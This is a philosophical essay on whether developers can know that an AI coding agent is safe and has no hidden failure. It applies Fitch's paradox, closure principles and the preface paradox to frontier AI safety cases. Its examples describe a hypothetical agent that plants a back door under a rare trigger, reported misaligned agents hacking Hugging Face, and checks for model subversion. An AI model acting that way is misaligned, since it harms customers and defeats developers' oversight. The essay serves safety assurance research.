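# Knowing a Joint Safety Claim: Conjunction, Hidden Failures and Safety Cases for AI Systems

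## Safety cases, knowledge and claims joined by "and"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, usually before a decision on whether the system may enter service. AI developers have recently begun writing them for their most capable models. These cases often rest on two claims joined by "and", that the model behaves acceptably where the developer examined it and that it has no hidden failure the examination missed. Developers can gather evidence for the first claim fairly easily, but the second is hard to establish, and whether they can know both together is an open question. The answer depends partly on engineering and partly on epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge.

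### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In the paper's example, the chance per year that the system causes an event with at least a thousand deaths must be below one in ten million. The arguments break this top claim into smaller claims until a test result or an expert's report can support each one. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who may use the system and with what safeguards. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

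Reviewers of a safety case look for defeaters, which are considerations that, if true, would undermine a claim or the evidence for it. Suppose a model scores well on a safety test, and the developer then discovers the test questions in the training data. The model may still be safe, but the score no longer supports the claim that it is. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, connect defeaters with the "conditions of rebuttal" of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who drew on court practice to describe how people argue outside mathematics.

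Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In many industries, safety had meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a firm could follow the rules without working out how its own plant might fail. Safety cases have spread, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work better than design rules, though most practitioners think that they work and some critics think that they give false assurance.

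Safety cases appealed to AI developers because they let a developer choose its own methods, provided it can explain why the results suffice. This flexibility matters because general-purpose models have no settled design rules and test methods go out of date quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research programme in 2024. OpenAI set out its own guidelines in September 2026, two months after its own misaligned agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement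 learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and leave out deployment. They include an organised search for defeaters. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, the training team has to answer it, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes that the company had already introduced.

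### The coding agent M

Suppose a company has trained a coding agent, M, and wants to release it to customers. M reads a customer's code, changes it, runs commands and submits the result. Some customers will let it work overnight unsupervised. The company has tested M on thousands of programming tasks, its own staff have used it for months, and outside testers have tried hard to provoke it into sabotage. The results are good. The safety case for M has two top-level claims.

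The behavioural claim, B, is that M behaves acceptably under the conditions tested and others like them. The absence claim, N, is that M has no hidden failure. A hidden failure is a disposition to do serious harm under some condition, when ordinary testing has not revealed that disposition. M could have such a disposition and never act on it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. For example, M might write sound code except in projects that use one particular payment library, where it would leave a back door. The joint claim is "B and N".

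Neither claim implies the other. If M deletes customers' files in plain view of the testers, B is false, but N may still be true because the failure is not hidden. If M has the back-door disposition and no tester used the payment library or anything much like it, N is false, but B may well be true.

N is the harder of the two because of its logical form. Let H(c) mean that M would do serious harm under condition c and that ordinary testing has not revealed this. Then N amounts to

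¬∃c H(c),

or in words: there is no condition c of which H is true. A single instance refutes a claim of this kind, and a list of clean results proves it only if the list is complete. Sometimes a complete list is within reach. Somebody who wants to know that there is no mouse in the cupboard can empty the cupboard. For M the conditions include every code base, every instruction and every combination of the two, along with software that nobody has written yet. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call an environment of this sort an open context: developers cannot specify it fully, it contains conditions that are unknown or even unknowable in advance, and it shifts over time. They had machines such as self-driving cars in mind, but a general coding agent is if anything worse off, since a car at least stays on the road.

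B is also a generalisation, because it covers both the tests that the company ran and "others like them". But the company can sample from the conditions that B covers, and if it samples well it can estimate how often M misbehaves there. Nobody knows how to draw a fair sample from all the conditions that N covers.

Something close to this gap between the two claims has already occurred. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group of the company's staff. The model produced new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and restored limited access. Some of these may not have been failures that do serious harm, so the episode is not a clean example of B without N, but it shows that a set of evaluations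 can miss failures that ordinary use soon reveals. Failures that need a rarer trigger would take longer to appear.

Feakins and colleagues think the AI industry habitually overlooks this gap. They say the usual AI safety case presents a model as safe because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it at release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and for which tests are only one part of the safety argument. Their criticism concerns a system's whole life rather than hidden failures specifically, but it applies especially to N. Finding nothing supports N only to the extent that the search was likely to find a failure if one existed.

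Some outside assessors are now looking at claims on both sides of the gap. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces four claims that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI. Two concern behaviour: strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) do not elicit subversion, and models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The other two are that training did not incentivise subversion and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. None of the four is N itself, but the last two support it by giving reasons to think that no such disposition arose, or that it would have come to light if it had.

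### Knowledge without certainty

To know the joint claim, the company must believe it, the claim must be true, and the company must have good grounds for believing it. The philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that these conditions are not enough. A safety engineer might read a report that M refused every request to write malware. She believes it, and it is true, but the report describes an older model, and a colleague filed it under M's name by mistake. Her belief is reasonable but true only by accident, so she does not know that M refused every request. Knowledge therefore also requires that the belief not be true by this sort of luck.

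Knowledge does not require certainty. *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly's survey of the debate for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a driver who parked in space 3b half an hour ago. The driver presumably knows that the car is there, even though thieves sometimes take cars. Fallibilism is the general view that a person can know something on grounds that do not guarantee it.

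Kaas and Habli apply fallibilism to safety cases, arguing that a safety claim justified by a safety case is a fallible claim to knowledge. They consider safety claims descriptive because, although deciding how much risk is acceptable takes a value judgement, whether a system meets that threshold is a matter of fact. Their main example is a hospital system that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. They argue that someone who makes a safety claim based on a good safety case claims to know it, not just to believe it. To deal with luck, they also require the belief to come from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs, such as reading and understanding the results of safety tests. The knowledge is fallible because safety cases use informal argument and new defeaters can always turn up. They add that infallible knowledge would be unattainable for AI anyway, because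 developers often cannot say exactly what function they want the system to learn, and they cannot read its reasoning off the network's internal connections or foresee every use.

Kaas and Habli write that fallible knowledge can turn out to be false. Strictly, this should be read as saying that the *claim* to know can turn out to be false. If M has a hidden failure, nobody ever knew N, however good their grounds were. The reliability condition also doesn't fully rule out luck. Reading test reports is a fairly reliable way to form beliefs, but the engineer with the misfiled report was still lucky. The condition is nevertheless useful for assessing claims to know N. A company can learn whether its tests of ordinary behaviour are reliable by checking them against what customers later experience. To learn whether its search for hidden failures is reliable, it needs cases in which somebody knows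 that there is a failure to find.

A rival view is that a safety case should provide a degree of confidence, not knowledge. Kaas and Habli mention a school of safety engineering that sees establishing confidence as a safety case's purpose, and they do not treat it as incompatible with their own position. Buhl and colleagues ask the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim. Rueß and Burton describe safe AI as managing uncertainty down to acceptable levels, and suggest the principle "as certain/confident as reasonably possibly", modelled on the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements give it "greater confidence" to proceed.

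The case for confidence is strong. Knowledge is all or nothing, while a decision about release depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If the company says only that it knows M is safe, the customer cannot tell whether the remaining doubt (the probability that the claim is false) is one in a hundred or one in a million.

A person can be highly confident of something without knowing it. The holder of one lottery ticket in a million can be almost completely confident that it will lose, but as Alspector-Kelly notes, it is widely agreed that she does not know this before the draw. Similarly, suppose that exactly one of a thousand earlier agents like M had a hidden failure. On that record alone, the company could be 99.9 per cent confident in N without ever having looked for hidden failures in M. A defender of confidence can reply that if the figure is right, so is the risk,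 wherever the figure came from. That seems correct for the decision to release M. It is less convincing when the company tells its customers flatly that M has no hidden failure, because people who hear a flat statement generally take the speaker to know it. Both standards are therefore useful, but N is hard to establish by either one. No such record of a thousand agents exists, so any figure for N needs some other basis.

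### Two rules for "and"

Write Kp for "the company knows that p". Two rules connect knowledge with the word "and". Distribution is the rule that whoever knows "p and q" knows p and knows q:

K(p ∧ q) → Kp ∧ Kq.

Someone who knows that the train leaves at nine from platform four knows that it leaves at nine. In general, a person who knows "A and B", and believes A because it follows from "A and B", knows A. Alspector-Kelly discusses this rule as "simplification closure" and reports that philosophers widely regard giving it up as extremely unintuitive. Robert Nozick did give it up, for reasons that bear directly on hidden failures, but the rule is the natural place to start.

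Agglomeration runs the other way. Whoever knows p and knows q, and puts them together, knows "p and q":

Kp ∧ Kq → K(p ∧ q).

The proviso matters because a person can know two claims without putting them together. A cook may know that the soup contains nuts and know that one of the guests is allergic to nuts, yet never think of both at once. Once she does, she knows the joint claim and takes the soup off the table. In a company, the team that tests M's behaviour might know B and the team that studies its internals might know N, but knowing the joint claim would still require somebody who can follow both. Agglomeration has a further weakness because small doubts about many separate claims add up.

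Distribution alone already yields a result about M. Suppose that the company knows the joint claim, K(B ∧ N). By distribution it knows N. Turn this around, and a company that does not know N does not know the joint claim either:

¬KN → ¬K(B ∧ N).

This derivation does not use the evidence for B. The company could therefore run a thousand times as many programming tasks and be no closer to knowing the claim at the top of its safety case, as long as the extra tasks bear only on B.

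People who prefer to speak of confidence do not escape, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts:

P(B ∧ N) ≤ P(N).

If the company gives B a probability of 0.999 and N a probability of 0.9, the joint claim has a probability of at most 0.9. Raising B's probability to 0.9999 does not change that limit.

The company could drop N from the top of the safety case and claim only B, but then the case would cover only conditions like those tested, and customers will soon use M in other conditions. It could add safeguards that limit the harm if N is false. OpenAI does some of this during training, where it relies heavily on isolated environments because, by its own account, it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Or the company could try to come to know N.

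Its prospects depend on which of three questions one asks: whether the company knows N now, whether it could come to know N with the means it has, or whether it could come to know N *together with* B. The company may not know N now but still be able to come to know it, for example if it has a good method of searching for hidden failures and has not yet used it.

The second and third are easier to confuse. If the company could know the joint claim, then by distribution it could know N. But it could be able to know N, and able to know B, without being able to know both together. Suppose a letter is sealed in an opaque envelope, and its owner can learn what it says only by opening the envelope. She can do that, or she can leave the envelope alone and check at noon that it is still sealed. She cannot know at noon both what the letter says and that nobody has opened the envelope. Agglomeration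 does not help her, because it applies to things a person knows at the same time, and she can have only one of these pieces of knowledge. The company could be in the same position with M. Suppose that a proper search for hidden failures takes six months and that the company retrains M every few weeks. It could know N about the version it had in the spring and B about the version it sells in the autumn, but never both about the same model. Frederic Fitch gave a purely logical version of the difficulty, in which each part of a claim is knowable but the whole is not, however much time anyone has.

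## The failure that nobody knows about

Engineers who write a safety case usually keep a list of the system's hazards. Suppose a cautious reviewer proposes adding "M has failure f, and nobody knows that it does" to M's list. Failure f could be the back door in projects that use the payment library. The entry may well be true, since perhaps nobody has ever run M on such a project. But nobody can know that it is true, however good the company's tests are, because anyone who knew it would know that M has f, and the entry would then be false.

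### Fitch's proof

Write f for "M has failure f", and let Kp now mean that somebody knows that p. The entry is then f ∧ ¬Kf. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that somebody knows it:

(1) K(f ∧ ¬Kf)

By distribution, whoever knows the whole entry knows each half:

(2) Kf ∧ K¬Kf

Nobody can know a falsehood. So if somebody knows that nobody knows f, then nobody knows f, and the right half of line 2 gives ¬Kf:

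(3) Kf ∧ ¬Kf

This is a contradiction, so the supposition was wrong:

(4) ¬K(f ∧ ¬Kf)

The argument has used no facts about M, only two rules about knowledge, so line 4 holds in every possible circumstance. With □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly":

(5) □¬K(f ∧ ¬Kf)

(6) ¬◇K(f ∧ ¬Kf)

Alonzo Church set out this argument in an anonymous referee's report in 1945, and Frederic Fitch published it in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), nobody identified Church as the referee until 2005.

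Philosophers call the result a paradox because it undermines the thesis that every truth is knowable, which several schools seem to have held. If some truth p is unknown, then "p, and nobody knows p" is also a truth, and by line 6 it is unknowable. So if every truth *can* be known, every truth *is* known, which is absurd. Timothy Williamson regards this as an embarrassment for those schools, not a paradox. The company doesn't need the general thesis, so only line 6 matters for M.

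In the encyclopedia, K means "somebody knows at some time", so nobody will ever know that the hazard list entry is true. A hazard list more naturally describes the present, which makes the result milder. Nobody can know today that M has f and that nobody knows it today, but somebody may know tomorrow that both were true.

### Each half within reach, but not both

The company could come to know f by running M on a project that uses the payment library. It could also come to know that nobody knows f. Perhaps the library came out yesterday, only the company has access to M, and its records show that nobody has tried the two together. Each half of the entry is then knowable, while the whole is not:

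◇Kf ∧ ◇K¬Kf, but ¬◇K(f ∧ ¬Kf).

Agglomeration is still a good rule for knowledge, but it fails for knowability, because the test that would show that the first half of the conjunction is true would make the second half false.

"It is possible to know" is a weak notion, and one might hope that a stronger one behaves better. Philosophers often speak of being *in a position to know* something. Williamson's idea is that the fact is open to view, even if the person has not yet looked. Write Rp for "the company is in a position to know that p" (R for "within reach"). Agglomeration for R would be the rule

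Rp ∧ Rq → R(p ∧ q).

Heylen (2016), in *Being in a position to know and closure*, argues that this rule is invalid. Suppose his office contains an even number of books, but he has never counted them and knows that he does not know the number is even. He could get up and count, so he is in a position to know that it is even. If R agglomerated, he would be in a position to know "the number is even and I do not know that it is", which Fitch's proof rules out. Heylen keeps four principles: whoever knows something is in a position to know it, whoever is in a position to know something could know it, knowledge distributes over "and", and knowledge entails truth. He gives up agglomeration for R. He also gives up the rule that someone in a position to know p and "if p then q" is in a position to know q, because that rule and a simple tautology together yield agglomeration.

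Sven Rosenkranz defended both rules in 2007. In his reply, *Being in a Position to Know and Closure* (2016), he accepts that both fail and gives his own example. A bougainvillea has exactly seven blossoms, a storm is about to hit it, and the only person present is too uninterested to count. That person is in a position to know that there are seven blossoms, and also in a position to know that nobody will ever know it. Rosenkranz later built a logic without the two rules. *Rosenkranz’s Logic of Justification and unprovability* (Heylen 2020) describes three rules that this logic keeps: whatever a person is in a position to know is true; a person is in a position to know every theorem of the logic; and if p provably entails q, then a person in a position to know p is in a position to know q. By the third rule, a company in a position to know "B and N" is in a position to know N. But the logic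 no longer lets us infer that a company in a position to know B and in a position to know N is in a position to know "B and N".

*Being in a position to know* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, 2021) shows that the trouble remains without distribution. It assumes only that knowing entails being in a position to know, which entails being able to know. Its main device is the sentence "everything is exactly as it actually is", where "actually" refers to the world as it really is. Logic alone guarantees that this sentence is true, yet it would have been false if anything had been different. So a person who does not know it could not have known it, because her knowing it would have been a difference and so would have made it false. The same is true of any conjunction that contains it.

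Suppose a tester knows, as a matter of logic, that "if M passed last night, then everything is as it actually is and M passed". She could learn that M passed by opening the log, but she has not. She is in a position to know both premises, but she could not have known the conclusion. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne therefore reject the second of Heylen's two rejected rules, and also the rule, which Rosenkranz keeps, that people are in a position to know every theorem. They think "in a position to know" means roughly "can know". On that reading the failures are unsurprising, since the owner of the sealed letter could also learn either of two things but not both.

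*Epistemic cans* finds that the phrase "in a position to know" is also ambiguous in ordinary use. In its example, Albert is in his study and would only have to get up and check to learn whether it is raining. Whether he is already in a position to know depends on how the phrase is read. A company with a good test that it has not run is in much the same state. If it writes in its safety case that it is "in a position to know" N, it should also state what it would still have to do to know N.

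Heylen's 2020 paper defends a weaker agglomeration rule. Suppose the company knows p, is in a position to know q, and would still know p if it came to know q. Then it is in a position to know "p and q". The book example does not refute this rule, because if Heylen counted the books, he would no longer know that he does not know the number to be even. Heylen does not prove the rule, but he argues that it is so close to a very modest one (whoever knows p and knows q is in a position to know both together) that it would be hard to reject the first and keep the second.

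This rule fits the joint claim well. Let p be B and q be N. Suppose the company knows B and has a good search for hidden failures that it has not yet run. The question is whether it would still know B after the search. It would if it left M unchanged until the search was over, but it might not if it kept retraining M in the meantime, as in the earlier example.

### Hard to know or impossible to know

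N is about failures that nobody has found, but it does not follow that nobody can know N either.

The reviewer's entry names a particular failure. The general claim that M has *some* failure nobody knows about is different, and people can know it. Suppose an automatic monitor records that M opened a back door last night in one of forty projects, but a fault has scrambled the rest of the record. The company knows that some condition makes M do this, and it knows that nobody knows which. With F(c) for "M does serious harm under condition c", the company can know

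∃c (F(c) ∧ ¬KF(c)),

though there is no particular condition c of which it could know "F(c), and nobody knows that F(c)". Fan (2023), in *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths*, mentions a parallel point by Roy Cook: people may know that there are unknowable truths even if nobody can know of any particular sentence that it is one.

The opposite general claim, that M has *no* failure nobody knows about, is

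¬∃c (F(c) ∧ ¬KF(c)).

People can also know claims of this form when they can check every condition, as with a heating controller that has only eight settings. N is very similar, since it is the claim that M has no failure that ordinary testing has not revealed. Fitch's proof does not rule out the company knowing N, or knowing "B and N".

N is still hard to know, for the reasons already given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Neil Tennant's distinction between truths that are unknowable for reasons of logic alone, which are the ones Fitch's proof concerns, and truths that may be unknowable because of their subject matter, such as a past event that left no recoverable trace. N might be unknowable in the second way if no feasible examination could tell M apart from a similar model with a very rare trigger. But showing this would take an argument about models and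 methods of search, which Fitch's proof doesn't provide. Without that argument, we can say only that nobody has yet found a way to know N. Treating N as unknowable in principle gives developers an excuse not to look for hidden failures, and lets critics dismiss the results of a good search before reading them.

The reviewer can replace the unknowable entry with "Nobody has run M on a project that uses this payment library." The company can know this, and it stays true until somebody runs the test, which is presumably what the reviewer wanted. Alternatively, the reviewer can write down a probability. If the company gives f a probability of 3 per cent and is certain that nobody knows f, it should also give the original entry a probability of 3 per cent. This is consistent with Fitch's proof, which rules out knowing the entry but not suspecting that it is true.

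### Telling the developer

The result changes when the ignorance belongs to somebody else. Suppose an outside auditor tries M with the payment library and finds the back door, and the developer has not heard. Write K_a for what the auditor knows and K_d for what the developer knows. The auditor can know "M has f, and the developer does not know it":

K_a(f ∧ ¬K_d f).

No contradiction follows, because the auditor's knowledge of f does not conflict with the developer's ignorance. If K_d replaces K_a at the front, lines 1 to 3 go through as before, so the developer cannot know this truth about itself. In Fan's everyday version, Ann cannot know that "It is raining but Ann does not know it", but Bob can. The encyclopedia has a similar case from Sten Lindström, in which an onlooker at a card game knows who holds the best hand and that none of the players knows it.

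Suppose the auditor now tells the developer, "M has f, and the developer does not know it." Public announcement logic, which Fan uses, models how such an announcement changes what people know. The model starts with all the possibilities that somebody cannot rule out. A truthful announcement deletes every possibility in which the announced sentence was false, and what people know then depends on the possibilities that remain. The developer starts with two possibilities, that M has f and that it does not. The auditor's sentence is true in the first and false in the second, so her announcement deletes the second. The developer now knows that M has f, so the auditor's sentence, which was true when she began to speak, is now false.

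Fan proves that, for any simple fact p, the sentence "p, and i does not know p" becomes false once somebody truthfully announces it. The logic assumes that everyone hears the announcement and accepts it. In a real company, an engineer might read the auditor's email and not believe it, and then the sentence might stay true for some time.

An auditor can avoid the problem by dating the finding: "On 3 March M had failure f, and on that day the developer did not know it." The developer can read this on 4 March and know all of it, and it will still be true in a year. An undated "the developer is unaware of this" stops being true once the developer has read and accepted it. An auditor who wants to withhold the details for a while can also truthfully say, "I have found a failure that you do not know about." This does not identify the failure, so the developer can know it without making it false,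 provided that it gives away nothing else.

Fan also uses announcements to define "knowable" precisely, counting a claim as knowable for a person if some truthful public announcement would leave that person knowing it. In this sense too, two knowable claims can have an unknowable conjunction, even when neither is a plain fact about the world. Fan constructs a case in which someone does not know p and does not know q. One announcement would let her know that she does not know p, and another that she does not know q, but none would let her know both together. The case requires that she not always know what she does not know, which is often true of large companies.

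### Could a reply to Fitch rescue joint knowability?

Philosophers have proposed many ways out of Fitch's paradox, but most of them defend some version of the thesis that every truth is knowable. Heylen (2016) points out that few of these proposals threaten line 6. The exceptions reject distribution, reject the principle that knowledge entails truth, or adopt a logic that tolerates contradictions.

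One group of replies restricts which truths are supposed to be knowable. Tennant limits the thesis to claims that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes the reviewer's entry by definition. Michael Dummett limits it to "basic" statements. For him, "p and q" is true when p and q are each true, even if nobody could know both together. Both therefore concede that a true conjunction can be unknowable.

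Restall (2008), in *Not every truth can be known (at least, not all at once)*, concedes that some truths cannot be known, but proposes that every truth is equivalent to a conjunction of truths that are each knowable. He also shows that this proposal is trivially true if two inconsistent claims are both knowable. For example, before a coin toss, somebody could come to know that the coin lands heads, or could come to know that it lands tails. So "N or heads" is knowable, and so is "N or tails". Since the coin cannot land both ways, the two claims together are equivalent to N, yet either can be known without any work on M. A safety case built from separate claims therefore gains very little from the mere fact that each claim is knowable on its own.

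Dorothy Edgington's reply distinguishes the situation in which somebody knows something from the situation that the knowledge is about. Nobody in the actual situation can know both that M has f and that nobody knows it. But in another possible situation, where somebody did test M with the payment library, that person might know that *in the actual situation* M has f and nobody knows it. Williamson objects that a thinker in a merely possible situation has no causal link to the actual one and so could not single it out in thought. Edgington has since defended her view for cases in which the possible thinker shares the relevant history with the actual world. Even if her view is right, it doesn't help the company, which needs to know things in its actual situation. A dated finding uses the same idea with times in place of possible situations. Williamson's objection doesn't apply to it, because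 a developer reading on 4 March has a causal link to 3 March.

Changing the logic mostly does not affect joint knowability. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from "p is not false" to "p". Its defenders can therefore avoid the conclusion that every truth is known, but the proof that nobody can know f ∧ ¬Kf is valid in their logic too. JC Beall challenges that proof by defending a logic in which some contradictions are true. He thinks there is independent evidence that "somebody knows p and nobody knows p" is sometimes one of them. A company that adopted this solution would have to say that it both knows and does not know about the back door, which would not be useful on a hazard list.

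Giving up the link between knowledge and truth does not help much either, since similar paradoxes arise for rational belief. Giving up distribution, as Nozick did, blocks the step from line 1 to line 2. But according to the encyclopedia, Williamson in 1993 and Mark Jago in 2010 constructed versions of the paradox that do not need distribution. The thesis that every truth is knowable therefore still faces a paradox without the rule, though these versions do not show that this particular entry would remain unknowable.

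In the most recent reply, *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, Fan (2026) argues that "every truth is knowable" should cover only claims that a person with limited mental capacity can grasp as candidates for knowledge. A person may be able to grasp p and to grasp q in this sense without being able to grasp "p and q". So the thesis never applies to "p, and nobody knows p", and Fan constructs a model in which the thesis holds although some truths are unknown. In that model, p and "nobody knows p" are each knowable but their conjunction is not, so joint knowability fails there as well. It seems strained to say that nobody can grasp the conjunction, since an auditor easily grasps the version about a developer. Fan would answer that people understand the sentence but cannot coherently treat it as something they might come to know.

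The other paradox in Fan's title comes from Lloyd Humberstone, and it bears on companies that divide up their safety work. Suppose a company says that its testing team and the team that studies M's internals together know every truth about M, meaning that for each truth, at least one of the teams knows it. Surprisingly, it follows that one of the teams knows every truth about M on its own. If neither did, there would be a truth p that the testing team does not know and a truth q that the internals team does not know. "p and q" is also a truth about M, so one of the teams knows it. If the testing team knows it, then by distribution that team knows p. If the internals team knows it, then that team knows q. Either case contradicts the assumption that neither team knows every truth.

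Two teams, one knowing only B and the other only N, are a small instance of this. Fan blocks Humberstone's general conclusion in the same way as Fitch's. Grasping a claim takes attention and memory, so two claims that different people can grasp separately may be too much for any one of them to grasp together. Anyone can hold "B and N" in mind, but the evidence for it may fill thousands of pages, more than one person can check.

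## A safety case with a hundred well-supported claims

Suppose the safety case for M rests on 100 claims, and the argument needs all of them. One claim is that the testers examined the same version of M that customers will get. Another is that the company's monitoring records every command M runs. The authors have checked each claim, believe it and give it a probability of 99 per cent. But reviewers found a mistake in every safety case the authors wrote before, so they write in the introduction that at least one of the 100 claims is false.

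Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described the same predicament for a writer who believes every statement in his book but also believes that some statement in it is false, because readers found errors in his earlier books. Each of these beliefs seems rational, yet they cannot all be true. Makinson's tentative answer is that a person can be rational in holding each of several beliefs without having a rational *set* of beliefs. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the writer can have a rational set only by changing his beliefs, although each of them seemed rational.

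The philosopher Henry Kyburg had published a similar puzzle a few years earlier. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. Ticket 1 has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, so it seems rational to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. Anyone who joins all these claims with "and" then accepts that no ticket will win, though one certainly will.

The lottery is more extreme because its players know from the start that the conjunction is false, while all 100 claims in the safety case may turn out to be true. Each of those claims also has its own evidence, such as a log or a test report, whereas the only evidence that ticket 1 will lose is the number of tickets.

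### Adding up the doubts

If the 100 claims are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others, the probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The authors are right to expect a mistake, since the probability of at least one is about 0.63. Even with only 69 such claims, the probability that all of them are true would be below one half.

Claims in a safety case are rarely independent, because the same people, tools and assumptions lie behind many of them. But there is a bound that holds without independence. The argument fails only if at least one claim is false, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Writing d for the doubt about each claim,

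1 − P(all true) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀.

Here the claims' probabilities of being false add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The probability that all the claims are true can be 0, as in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, where each ticket has a 99 per cent chance of losing but they cannot all lose. If instead all 100 claims are true or false together because they depend on one fact, such as that nobody tampered with the logs, the probability that all are true is 0.99. So if we know only that each claim is 99 per cent probable, the probability that all 100 are true could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.99.

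In general, for n claims,

max(0, P₁ + … + Pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(P₁, …, Pₙ).

These are known as the Fréchet bounds. For M, the lower bound guarantees a total doubt under 5 per cent only if the average doubt per claim is below 0.0005, so a typical claim needs a probability above 99.95 per cent. Showing that the claims are independent would hardly help, because a typical claim would still need about 99.949 per cent.

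With two claims, the bounds can be very tight. If B has a probability of 0.99 and N has 0.70, the joint claim has a probability between 0.69 and 0.70. Making B certain would raise this to exactly 0.70, while raising N to 0.80 instead would put it between 0.79 and 0.80. The weaker claim limits the joint probability, so the company should spend its next month on N.

A safety case could also tolerate some false claims. If the 100 claims are independent, the probability that at most two are false is about 0.92, and the probability that at most three are false is about 0.98. A safety case that still worked after losing any three claims would therefore probably succeed. Most safety cases cannot lose just any three claims, and a case for the joint claim certainly cannot lose N.

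### Knowing each claim but not all of them

The corresponding rule for knowledge is multi-premise closure, the general form of agglomeration. Under this rule, someone who knows several claims and competently deduces a conclusion from them, while still knowing them, knows the conclusion. In *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) sets out what she considers the best case against the rule.

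People know things that have a small chance of being false. Someone holding a pen over a table knows that it will land there if she drops it, even if physics leaves a minute chance that it will pass through. Knowledge also excludes luck, which is why the engineer with the misfiled report did not know that M had refused every request. If a belief with a high chance of being false turns out to be true, anyone who holds it is lucky. But enough independent claims, each with a small chance of being false, make a conjunction with a high chance of being false. Someone who believes the conjunction is therefore lucky at best, and does not know that the conjunction is true.

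By this argument, M's authors could know each of the 100 claims, deduce that all of them are true, and be right, yet still not know that all of them are true. Their record of past mistakes supports the same conclusion. Lasonen-Aarnio notes that such evidence seems to act as a defeater for the conjunction but to leave the person's knowledge of each claim intact.

Kyburg gave up agglomeration, though as a principle about rational acceptance rather than knowledge. He would let the authors accept each claim without accepting the conjunction. This avoids accepting an outright contradiction, but Lasonen-Aarnio points out that a lottery player still accepts claims that cannot all be true. Losing agglomeration is a considerable drawback for a safety case, which is meant to take a reviewer from the supporting claims to the top claim. The authors would have to justify that step separately, presumably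 by calculating a probability.

A more radical solution is to stop accepting claims and only assign probabilities to them. This removes the paradox, because "each claim is 99 per cent probable" and "the conjunction is 37 per cent probable" are consistent. The approach suits the decision whether to release M, but it is harder to follow in everyday work. An engineer who sets up the monitoring has to take many things as settled, such as which version of M is on the server, and cannot keep track of a probability for each of them in everything she does.

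Other philosophers would rather keep agglomeration. John Hawthorne discussed the accumulation of risk in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), but he also saw a serious drawback to giving up the rule. Someone who claims to know each of several things but won't claim to know them all seems to be taking something back. Williamson goes further and accepts improbable knowledge. As *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* notes, he challenged the assumption that nobody can know a claim with a low chance of being true. On his view, a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. If M's authors could not easily have been wrong about any of the 100 claims, they could not easily have been wrong about the conjunction either, because a conjunction is false only if one of its claims is false, however many claims it joins.

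His result depends on a strict reading of "could not easily have been wrong". On a looser reading, a belief has to be true in most nearby situations, say nine out of ten, and then small exceptions add up as small chances of error do. But even if the strict reading is right, improbable knowledge is of limited use to the company. It might know that all 100 claims are true, yet there would still have been a 63 per cent chance that something in its argument was false. Customers should hear that figure before they let M work overnight.

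### Risk in the reasoning itself

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that deduction can be unsafe even from a single known premise, because people can make mistakes when they reason.

In Lasonen-Aarnio's example, someone correctly believes that she will be about 175.9 centimetres tall next week, and deduces that her height will be between 175 and 176. A hormone has given her a 10 per cent chance of growing by at least a centimetre before then. Independently, there was a 10 per cent chance that she would draw the wrong conclusion from her premise. Suppose that knowledge requires being right in at least 90 per cent of nearby situations. Her premise and her reasoning each just meet that standard, but the premise is true and the reasoning correct in only 81 per cent of those situations. In at least 18 per cent, she ends up with a false belief about her height. So she knows the premise and competently deduces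 the conclusion, but does not know the conclusion. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that we should either accept both single-premise and multi-premise closure or reject both, and suggests that both need a condition that the combined risk be small.

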